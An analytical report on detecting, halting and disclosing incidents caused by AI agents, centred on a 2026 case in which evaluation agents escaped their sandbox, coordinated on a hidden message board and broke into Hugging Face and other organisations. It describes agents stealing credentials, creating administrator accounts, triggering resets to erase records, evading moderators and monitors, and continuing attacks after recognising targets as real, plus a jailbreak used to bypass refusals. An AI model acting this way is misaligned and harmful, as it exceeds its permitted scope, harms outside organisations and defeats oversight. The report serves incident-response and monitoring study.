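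Small demonstrations give even less evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents three minimal prototypes, built to illustrate that such systems are feasible, not to measure how often they are right. Suppose a prototype classifies all six of its test alerts correctly. A system with a true accuracy of 70% would do that about 12% of the time. By the same calculation as for planted events, a perfect score on six alerts is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. If only three of the six were attacks, the system could be missing up to 63% of attacks. Such a test can show that the software runs and its parts work together, but it gives almost no evidence about whether to trust the verdicts.

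### Judging the written report

None of the scores above measures whether an agent can write a good incident report. ALERT-BENCH requires a justification but scores only the decision, and SIABench scores individual answers. An agent could make the right decision and still point investigators to the wrong account in its report.

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, used 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to draw up a checklist for evaluating such reports, then built a system in which a language model applies it. The checklist covers whether a report gives a clear conclusion, describes the impact, prioritises next steps and suits its reader. It also covers the technical explanation and the record of how the investigators reached it. The work leaves report generation out of scope, so it doesn't show how good AI-written reports are.

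The checklist is still useful for an inspector. In the spending case, Rao needs the conclusion and the next step at the top, while the statistics office needs the account, the file and the exact times. But a grader that reads only the report can't verify that the events in it happened. A separate program should look up every log entry the report cites, and a person should check that those entries support the conclusion.

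### Recorded attacks and AI agents

None of the benchmarks in these papers includes an incident caused by an AI agent. Their recordings mostly show conventional attacks on websites, accounts and networks. Some of what an investigating agent learns from those cases, such as how to search logs and build a timeline, will carry over to incidents caused by AI agents, but some of it could mislead an inspector.

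The spending agent's login succeeded at the first attempt with a valid password. All 433 alerts about successful mail server logins in ALERT-BENCH's main sample are harmless, so a company that adjusted its inspector to score well on that sample could easily teach it to close an important alert like the one about the spending agent.

Behaviour that suggests an intruder in a person's account can be normal for an agent. An agent may work from data centres in London and New York within the same minute, so CORTEX's travel check would raise false alarms. The Strategist in AIDA suspected the mail user because the logins were too fast for a person, but nearly everything an agent does is that fast. An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a rapid series of logins as normal automation when the agent is trying passwords it has found.

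ALERT-BENCH labels an alert as an attack if it matches a labelled attack event, but the inspector also has to decide whether access was authorised. In the spending case, whether the login was authorised depends on the task's written limits as well as the logs. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts remain ambiguous without information such as account roles and approved maintenance, which their agents didn't have. The agents also had no transcript from a suspect AI system, with its stated reasons and any hostile text it had read.

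A more relevant test could use pairs of agent runs with almost identical logs, one authorised and one not. The inspector would get the transcripts, the written limits and a live SIEM, and would have to find the record that distinguishes the two runs. Red-team runs could supply the unauthorised cases without anyone attacking a real organisation.

### When the model refuses to help

Investigators have to read malicious code, stolen passwords and attackers' commands, and a commercial model may refuse to analyse them because the request looks like an attempt to carry out an attack. After the July 2026 breach, commercial models reportedly refused to analyse the attack code for Hugging Face's responders, so the team ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines.

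Jajodia and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on their test tasks. They used a known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety rules, so that GPT-5 would complete every incident. Its SIABench scores therefore show what it can do when its refusals are bypassed. A company shouldn't rely on a jailbreak during an emergency, because the developer may have blocked it by then.

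A local model avoids the provider's usage checks and keeps the evidence, including any live credentials, inside the company. It may still refuse some requests because of its training. It doesn't have to be large. With AIDA's procedure, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952 on the 300-alert test. Other open-weight models, including some many times larger, did far worse with the same procedure. The test involved searching logs and judging alerts, so it doesn't show that a small model can analyse unfamiliar attack code.

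A company should therefore choose its backup model before an incident and try it on old samples of malicious code. It should also record a refusal as a failed check, as AIDA's Executor does when a search doesn't run. Otherwise, an inspector could mistake a file the model refused to read for one in which it found nothing wrong.

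## Deciding when to stop the inspected system

The agent can keep working while staff investigate, so they have to decide whether to stop it without yet knowing what happened. The best-documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI later published what its staff had noticed over the preceding weeks and how they responded.

### Signals and decisions from May to July

Some of the early activity took place during training. The breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

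| Date, 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | No halt recorded |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep in the research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline and rebuilt it |
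| 7 July | No new alert reported | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | No alert reported while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unidentified AI agent | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |
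| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

Before a company stops an agent, someone has to notice the behaviour (detection) and understand what it means (interpretation). The information then has to reach whoever is responsible for the agent (ownership), and that person needs the power to stop it (authority).

In May, a team detected both the message board and the forbidden internet access. The most likely failure was that nobody was responsible for acting on what the team found. OpenAI does not record anyone escalating it, and the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know that the message board existed.

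On 27 June the responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They had the main facts and still advised against a halt, so interpretation failed. OpenAI has not published their reasoning, but scanning a network is normal for an agent in an attack test, which may have made the alert look harmless. The responders did not discover until 5 July that the agents had gained administrator control of the package server on the evening of 26 June. Authority may have failed too, because OpenAI does not say who made the final decision or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves.

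The July discovery happened because the agents' heavy use had crashed the server. This time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. But the leaders in charge treated the problem as a compromised server rather than agents looking for a way out. Other staff had found the message board eight days earlier, so this was again a failure of ownership. The rebuild accidentally erased the board but did not remove the agents' reason for using it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the later message board.

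OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July with that incomplete information. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and OpenAI's agents were back on the internet at 00:06.

Detection then failed for eleven days. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents found the intruders and shut them out. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally", which gives the company more credit than the later timeline supports. The alert of 19 July was about what agents were by then doing inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face only after finding the stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

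The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved the challenge that the evaluation had set it. OpenAI does not explain the delay. It plans to build a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so. OpenAI was still finding things to switch off after it decided to stop, and it shut down the last known copy from the main model's family on 29 July.

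### What METR could confirm

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account, and it covers the agents' behaviour rather than the company's. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, with GPT-5.6 Sol agents doing most of the reading. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation process, so METR could not say whether the advice of 27 June was reasonable.

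METR found that about 1,200 agents joined the main message board and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. On the morning of 11 July, participation among the board's agents rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. A company that took a day to decide whether to stop the agents would have acted only after this escalation was over.

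METR also found that people could not have relied on the agents to raise the alarm. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none of these agents did so. One agent called for urgent containment after seeing a private key, but it posted the request on the agents' own message board.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know which one or why. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents went on to copy Hugging Face's source code. The stoppage was the largest interruption of the attack before Hugging Face cut the agents off, and it may have been an accident.

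OpenAI and METR also described the agents' motives differently. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents wanted test solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers and feared that the program would reject them. OpenAI's August account also describes this fear. Responders who wait for a settled explanation before stopping an agent could wait for weeks.

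Some readers thought METR's access was too limited. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such access would be particularly useful for examining the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because an outsider could interview the people who made them.

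Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its shorter summary, published the same day, says "should have". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes a stronger claim to OpenAI than it made. An earlier halt might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI interrupted its evaluations on 5 July and agents escaped again within hours of the restart. A halt in May or June would have helped only if staff had used the time to find out why the agents were communicating.

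### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how sure responders need to be before they stop an agent. Let C be the cost of stopping harmless work, L the loss if a real incident continues, and p the probability that the incident is real. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the company regrets the halt only if the alarm was false. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of pL. Halting is cheaper when

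pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that a false halt costs $50,000 in lost computing and staff time.

| Loss from a missed incident | Halt if the chance of a real incident exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 33% |
| $1 million | 4.8% |
| $10 million | 0.5% |

With $10 million at stake, the company should halt even when an alert is 99% likely to be false. Continuing would have an expected cost of $100,000, against $49,500 for halting.

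These figures are invented, and OpenAI has published no equivalents, but they suggest how the on-call staff could have gone wrong on 27 June. The staff already knew that agents were communicating and using the package server to move around the network, so they had little doubt that the behaviour was real. But they may have underestimated the loss, L. If they believed that the sandbox would hold, the worst outcome they could foresee was a spoiled test, which hardly justifies an expensive halt. Responders should therefore estimate L assuming that the next barrier will also fail.

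The formula also assumes that a halt prevents the entire loss. If it would prevent only a share r of the loss, the threshold becomes C / (C + rL). When 90% of the damage is already done, r is 0.1, and the threshold in the $10 million case rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. An alert with a 1% chance of being real would justify a halt at the start of the incident but not at that stage, which is a reason to halt early, while the evidence is still weak.

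The same comparison applies to a restart. On 7 July OpenAI had to weigh the cost of further delay against the chance that agents would find another way out. At $50,000 a day, ten more days of investigation would have cost $500,000. With $10 million at stake, that delay would have been worthwhile if it could prevent a second escape that was more than about 5% likely. The agents had just taken over a server and nobody had yet explained their behaviour, so an estimate below 5% would have been hard to defend.

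### Why the rule fails at a thousand alerts a day

Suppose the company gets a thousand alerts a day and each is 1% likely to be real. Under the rule it should halt the system a thousand times a day, and the 990 false halts would cost $49.5 million. By these estimates halting still saves money, because the ten real incidents would have cost $100 million. But no company could survive ten $10 million incidents a day, so the 1% estimate or the $10 million estimate must be wrong for most of these alerts.

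A more realistic company would have one such incident a month. The chance that a given alert is real would then be 1 in 30,000, or about 0.003%, far below the 0.5% threshold. If the company followed the rule, it would never halt on an alert alone and would lose $10 million a month. If it halted on every alert, it would spend about $1.5 billion a month. Neither policy is acceptable, so the company needs better evidence or cheaper halts.

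A second check can provide better evidence. To raise the chance from 1 in 30,000 to the threshold, it must be about 150 times as likely to confirm a real incident as a false alarm. If it confirmed 90% of real incidents and 0.6% of false alarms, for example, the company would have about 180 false halts a month, costing $9 million, and would prevent an average of $9 million in losses, so it would only break even. On single actions, the second check that Anthropic measured was less than 20 times as likely to confirm a real incident as a false alarm, which suggests that one extra look by a similar model may not be enough.

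Cheaper halts lower the threshold. If pausing one agent for half an hour costs $50, the threshold falls to 0.0005%, and the company can afford to pause the agent behind every alert, at a cost of about $1.5 million a month. But pausing one agent works only if the problem is confined to that agent. Pausing one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have achieved little, since the others could have used whatever it had already posted.

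The company should also group related alerts before counting them. A thousand alerts could come from a thousand unrelated mistakes, or from a thousand agents using the same message board. In the second case, the company has one decision to make, and the number of agents involved is evidence that the incident is real.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Under a procedure OpenAI published in August 2026, when a chain-of-thought monitor finds concerning behaviour, the system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. Only the most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

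The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas now it would stop unless somebody showed that the alert was false. Requiring conclusive proof is close to the $10 million case, in which staff would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the alert was false before letting the agent continue. The responders on 27 June could not have met that standard, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

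The rule would have applied only if the system had treated the alert as severe, and a port sweep might not have qualified. OpenAI says it is developing a framework that sets the required response for each level of severity. The behaviours it lists include attempts to bypass a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff saw in May.

The notification target and the pause rule set separate time limits that add up, so an agent could keep running for an hour after the monitor finds a problem, even if everyone meets the targets. That would still have been a large improvement on the response of 19 July. If the hour had started with the alert at 12:03, the agent would have been paused by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the time OpenAI gives for the theft of the 956 secrets. But that alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute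 pause rule only for its chain-of-thought monitors.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) of the workloads it covers, though the figure varies widely between them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. A run that used $1 million of inference would cost about $200,000 to monitor. If a serious incident costs $10 million, the monitoring pays for itself when it lowers the chance of one by at least two percentage points per run. These figures exclude the cost of on-call staff and of the harmless work they pause.

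The requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) and all evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra models, OpenAI extended it to every use that involves tools. Weaker models can also do damage, so the capability threshold is a compromise between cost and coverage.

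### Advice, pause and automatic shutdown

An inspector can have more or less power over the system it watches.

| Level of authority | Who stops the agent | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Someone else, if they accept the advice | Hours or days | Nobody may act |
| Pause | A responder on call | Up to an hour under OpenAI's targets | The responder may be slow or mistaken |
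| Automatic shutdown | A program | Seconds or minutes | Harmless work stops and evidence may disappear |

Letting the inspector advise while a person decides works well if the inspector raises many false alarms, because the person can filter them out, but it works badly if the inspected agent acts faster than the person can respond. The events of 27 June also show that advice can discourage a halt, because a manager who stops the run after experts have called stopping unnecessary has to justify the cost.

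A pause is easier to justify because staff can reverse it. Ideally it freezes the agent with its memory and files intact, so that investigators can examine them and harmless work can continue later. OpenAI lets paged responders end an experiment without waiting for a manager's approval. It is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page quickly. Its stated end goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

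Automatic shutdown makes most sense where a boundary is clear and a program can check it. If a request from a sealed container reaches the company's canary server, containment has failed and a person has little to interpret. The inspector's own hourly probes would have to run under a separate identity, or each successful probe would shut down everyone's work. When a chain-of-thought monitor flags an agent as apparently deceptive, that is a weaker basis for automatic termination, and pausing the agent would be more sensible.

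A shutdown can also destroy evidence. METR found that many transcripts lacked small parts of the agents' activity, often because their containers had reset. It also found that some agents had tried to trigger resets to create such gaps. The shutdown program should therefore save the records before it deletes anything.

Stopping the agents does not remove the access they have gained. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A complete halt therefore includes ending the runs, cancelling credentials, deleting unauthorised accounts and clearing shared storage.

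Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping because a mistaken restart can cause a breach, while a mistaken pause usually just delays work. An operator could reasonably let any on-call responder pause a run but require a second person, who has seen every earlier alert about those agents, to approve restarting it. OpenAI says it will define who may approve a restart.

### Would the new safeguards have caught the breach?

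OpenAI says that its current, expanded chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team in July, more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that auto-review, its current checker for coding agents, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI reconstructed both results after it knew what the agents had done.

The claim about paging is plausible. The agents wrote openly about breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The monitor also had many chances. METR counted 53 agents on the main message board three hours after its first message, about 50 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed private data. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each of those agents,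 it would have caught at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9^53 ≈ 99.6%

The agents ran mostly on the same model, so a monitor that misread one might have misread the rest, and the true figure could be much lower. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol readers, for example, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious.

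OpenAI also had hindsight. For its review of old transcripts, it made the monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Its published account does not make clear whether the monitor in the reconstruction had those improvements. If it did, the result shows that the monitor can find a repeat of July's events, which is easier than finding a new kind of escape.

An alert a day before the Hugging Face breach might still have been too late for others. OpenAI's replay of the incident raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. Counting back 30 hours from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data gives 22:38 on 9 July. By then, agents had spent about 14 hours running commands inside an application that a customer hosted on Modal, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI's wording means the alert could have come earlier, and how much earlier would affect how much it could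 have helped that customer.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects more broadly that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because finding bad behaviour in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. He wrote before OpenAI published its technical report, but that report gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't resolve his objection. His conclusion is too strong for July, when hundreds of agents were misbehaving at once and a monitor needed to catch only a few. It applies better to an ordinary day, when one real case may be hidden among a thousand false alarms and tired staff have 30 minutes to judge each alert.

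The evidence for auto-review is weaker. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs it tested or how it chose them. Elsewhere in the same report, it says only that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, which could be far fewer than most. A replay also cannot show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They had spent days looking for ways round other obstacles, and after a blocked action they might have tried a route that auto-review does not check.

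Auto-review is also hard to use in this kind of test. OpenAI had switched off its usual protections to measure how well the models could attack software. A reviewer that refused every attack would have ruined the measurement, so it would have needed instructions to allow attacks only on the assigned target. A monitor that only pages staff avoids this problem because it doesn't interfere with the agent's actions before someone decides to stop the run.

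OpenAI could test both claims more convincingly by fixing the versions of the monitor and the reviewer in advance and letting outsiders choose the transcripts. The sample should include many ExploitGym runs in which agents attacked only their assigned targets, since those are most likely to cause false alarms. The responders should also take part, without knowing which alerts are real, because the people who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

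## Finding missed incidents and reporting them

Some of the 2026 incidents happened in runs that no monitor covered, and monitors can also miss incidents in the runs they check. A company finds these incidents by searching the records of runs that ended weeks or months earlier. It then has to tell the organisations whose systems its agents entered, which took OpenAI another month in the Medicare case.

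### Searching old runs

Suppose the company in the spending example has 10.1 million finished runs on file. Having a language model read them all, at 50,000 tokens each and $1 per million tokens, would cost about $505,000. The search therefore starts with a cheap filter of simple rules, which keeps any run that contacted an address outside its written limits or presented a credential other than its own. A language model then reads those runs, and people check the ones it flags.

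| Stage | Runs examined | Runs passed on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10,100,000 | 100,000 | Very little |
| Language model | 100,000 | 500 | $5,000 |
| People, at 20 minutes a run | 500 | 40 confirmed | 167 hours |

The filter should err towards keeping runs, since a harmless run that gets through costs only five cents of model time. Investigators can also use what they learn from one incident to find others. After confirming the spending run, they can search every other run for the account name moss, and may find agents that used the same password months later.

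The company still doesn't know how many incidents the filter discarded, so it has people read a random sample of the discarded runs. Suppose they read 10,000 of the 10 million and find no incidents. By the 3/n rule used for planted events, up to about 0.03% of the discarded runs, or about 3,000, could still be incidents. That is 75 times the 40 incidents the search confirmed, so the company has little basis for saying that there were only 40.

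Lowering the limit to 100 runs would require a clean sample of 300,000, or about 100,000 hours of reading. Sampling where harm to outsiders is most likely takes less reading. If network records show that 500,000 of the discarded runs sent traffic outside the company, a clean sample of 10,000 from that group limits the missed incidents there to about 150. The company should select the group from network records rather than the sandbox settings, which may be wrong.

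These limits also assume that the readers recognise every incident they read. If they would recognise only 80% of them, the limit of 3,000 runs rises to 3,750. The number of separate break-ins could be lower than the number of runs, since about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face alone.

### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

OpenAI's review grew out of its investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July. eSecurity Planet reported that by the end of that month, OpenAI had found that the agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It then widened the search to its models' other activity on the internet. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that staff are working back through the records month by month, looking for unauthorised access or changes to websites, actions involving passwords,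 use of APIs and sensitive credentials.

The review covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day. If all the data were text, it would be about 12.5 quadrillion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. Having a language model read everything at $1 per million tokens would cost $12.5 billion, which is 68 years of spending at $500,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than that rate for its own computing, and some of the data may be duplicates or images, but cheaper methods must still be setting most of it aside. The volume and cost are therefore poor measures of how thorough the review is. A better measure would be the share of records that no model or person reads, along with the results of checking a sample of them.

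OpenAI's live monitoring has the same layered design. According to Business Today, the first layer is a set of activation probes, which look for patterns in the numbers inside a model as it works. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents study the full transcript before a person gets involved. Activation probes are harder to use on old runs because a transcript doesn't contain those internal numbers, so the company would have to feed it back through the same model.

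Models have already reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's coding agents. AI News says real work is worth checking because many of the behaviours appear only in long sessions with many tools, and tests before release tend not to produce them. OpenAI has also described using a reasoning model to find failures that users hadn't noticed, by studying how they reacted in past conversations. That method is of little use for the 2026 incidents, because many of the agents involved were working in training or tests with no user to react.

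The published totals count either incidents or notified organisations, and a single incident can affect many organisations. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, quote one person's estimate that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. That total excludes a case OpenAI found on 29 September and disclosed on 2 October, in which agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and taken non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI expects to notify more organisations, and the review will take months.

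Seetharaman and colleagues report that company lawyers discouraged the people investigating the Hugging Face breach from extending their work to other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Two people familiar with the investigation also described it as locked down and unusually compartmentalised. An investigator who can't see another team's findings can't search for the account names or addresses in them, and so may miss related incidents.

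### How Anthropic found three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search for missed incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. They had identified three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

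Anthropic doesn't describe how it searched the transcripts. Reading them all, at ten minutes each, in the week before publication would have taken more than 400 people, so software probably did most of the sorting.

All three incidents came from exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided it.

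| Model | What it did | What it did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered the possibility early on, then decided it was in a simulation |
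| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had detected anything. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time, or checking the internet connections before the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

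Anthropic's search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many it missed. Even if it had checked a random 3,000 of the remaining runs and found nothing, there could still have been about 141 more bad runs. Its post is still good evidence that old records are worth searching and that one company's disclosure can prompt others to look. Google and Meta also reported finding similar behaviour after the Hugging Face breach led them to search.

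### Who notices first

| Case | Who found the activity | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own security team and AI agents | Hugging Face announced it |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic, in old records | Anthropic told the organisations, then the public |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in old records | OpenAI emailed the Australian government |
| German wiki | OpenAI, and separately outside researchers | The researchers' findings reached the press |
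| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Transluce, an AI research nonprofit | Transluce published its findings |

The wiki case shows that finding an incident and reporting it are separate problems. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site that anyone can edit, and used it to share advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it.

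Outside researchers can see only what agents leave in public. The Next Web calls the researchers' original attribution circumstantial because it relied on account names and on traffic from Microsoft's cloud, which many others besides OpenAI use. OpenAI later acknowledged the activity, which settles the attribution in this case. But no outsider could have found the Medicare access the same way, since an agent that only reads a file leaves nothing on the open web.

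The organisations that agents enter have the server logs, but they often fail to notice the intrusions. Yeni Şafak reports that none of the Indian organisations covered by CERT-In's October advisory had detected the intrusions themselves. The agents' developers had reported them voluntarily. This finding is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because an organisation that did catch an agent would probably have recorded an ordinary attack, and the case might never have reached CERT-In as an intrusion by an agent. It is still a strong reason for developers to report intrusions. Some of the organisations were attacked repeatedly within days because they hadn't fully fixed the weakness.

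### Public pages and restricted files

A count of affected organisations can easily mix break-ins with ordinary copying from websites. Asymmetric Security, a security company, reported that data had been taken from the websites of 55 organisations. Including that figure in a count of break-ins would require first separating pages that anyone could open from files that the owner had restricted. Copying public pages can overload a server or break a site's terms of use, but it doesn't reveal anything the owner meant to keep private.

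OpenAI said its models had collected data from two US government sites, those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. The case of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is less clear. Transluce says OpenAI agents bypassed the institute's anti-bot controls. Even if every page behind those controls was public, the institute had refused entry to programs, so the agents exceeded their authority. The harm is probably much smaller than at the Medicare portal.

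OpenAI's total of a hundred notified organisations needs the same care, because the company's low threshold for notifying, though sensible for warnings, makes the total a poor measure of break-ins. OpenAI says it errs on the side of notifying when a model's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* adds that the company also notifies organisations when a model may have disrupted an online service or harmed a website in other ways, including through "agent spam", unwanted posts that someone else has to clean up.

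### What a useful report contains

An organisation that receives a report has to find the event in its own logs, judge the damage and close the gap. For the spending run, a first notice to the statistics office might read:

```
notice       T-118, first notice, sent 18 June 14:00 UTC
time         18 June, 10:03:31 to 10:03:52 UTC
identity     our AI agent run-7f31, logged in as "moss"
came from    203.0.113.24
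systems      stats.example.gov, login page and /restricted/
data         downloaded claims.csv; no sign of any changes
evidence     tool-call log and transcript, both preserved
confidence   certain    the login and the download
             likely     nobody had authorised the login
             unknown    whether the file identifies patients
containment  agent stopped 10:31; our copy of the file locked
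             THE PASSWORD STILL WORKS
please       cancel the password and keep your logs
contact      Rao, by phone or email; next update 19 June
```

The notice needs the network address as well as the agent's name, because the office's server never recorded the name "run-7f31". The confidence lines allow the company to send the notice before it has finished investigating. The notice names the account but leaves out the password, since people forward emails. It doesn't explain why the agent did this, because the office can cancel the password without knowing.

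Rao and the company's security team should get a fuller version, with the transcript and the written limits. The notice to the office should go to whoever handles its security. Many organisations list a security contact in a file on their website called security.txt, and a phone call can confirm that someone has read the notice. If nobody answers, the national cybersecurity agency can usually pass the warning on. A regulator may need its own version, and telling the public can wait until the office has fixed the security gap.

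### The Medicare case, from access to notice

| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gets round the Medicare statistics portal's restrictions | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the access in its records | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a general government inbox | 84 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

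An agent can do damage in seconds, so faster searching would not have protected the files, but it could have shortened the initial 54-day period when nobody knew the portal had a weakness. In a later case, in September, a model reached the internet through the DNS error. OpenAI's live monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The next 30 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first, but the Australians needed only the time, the address and the method to act. Until they had those, anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it. OpenAI's choice of recipient added to the problem, because staff who sort general enquiries may not recognise an urgent security warning. Albanese said he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the process was unacceptable.

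OpenAI reported the New South Wales case faster than the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, after a 48-hour review. OpenAI took longer to find the access than in the Medicare case, at least 91 days, but gave notice in about two days instead of 30. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI had apologised to Australia, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce. Political pressure may explain the speed better than any new procedure, but the case shows that notice need not take a month.

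### When a company calls it misalignment

The Business Times reports that OpenAI later defended its silence about the wiki, saying that the episode was not a security incident and that the company had described similar behaviour before. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security matter, but later concluded that models had caused it by "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

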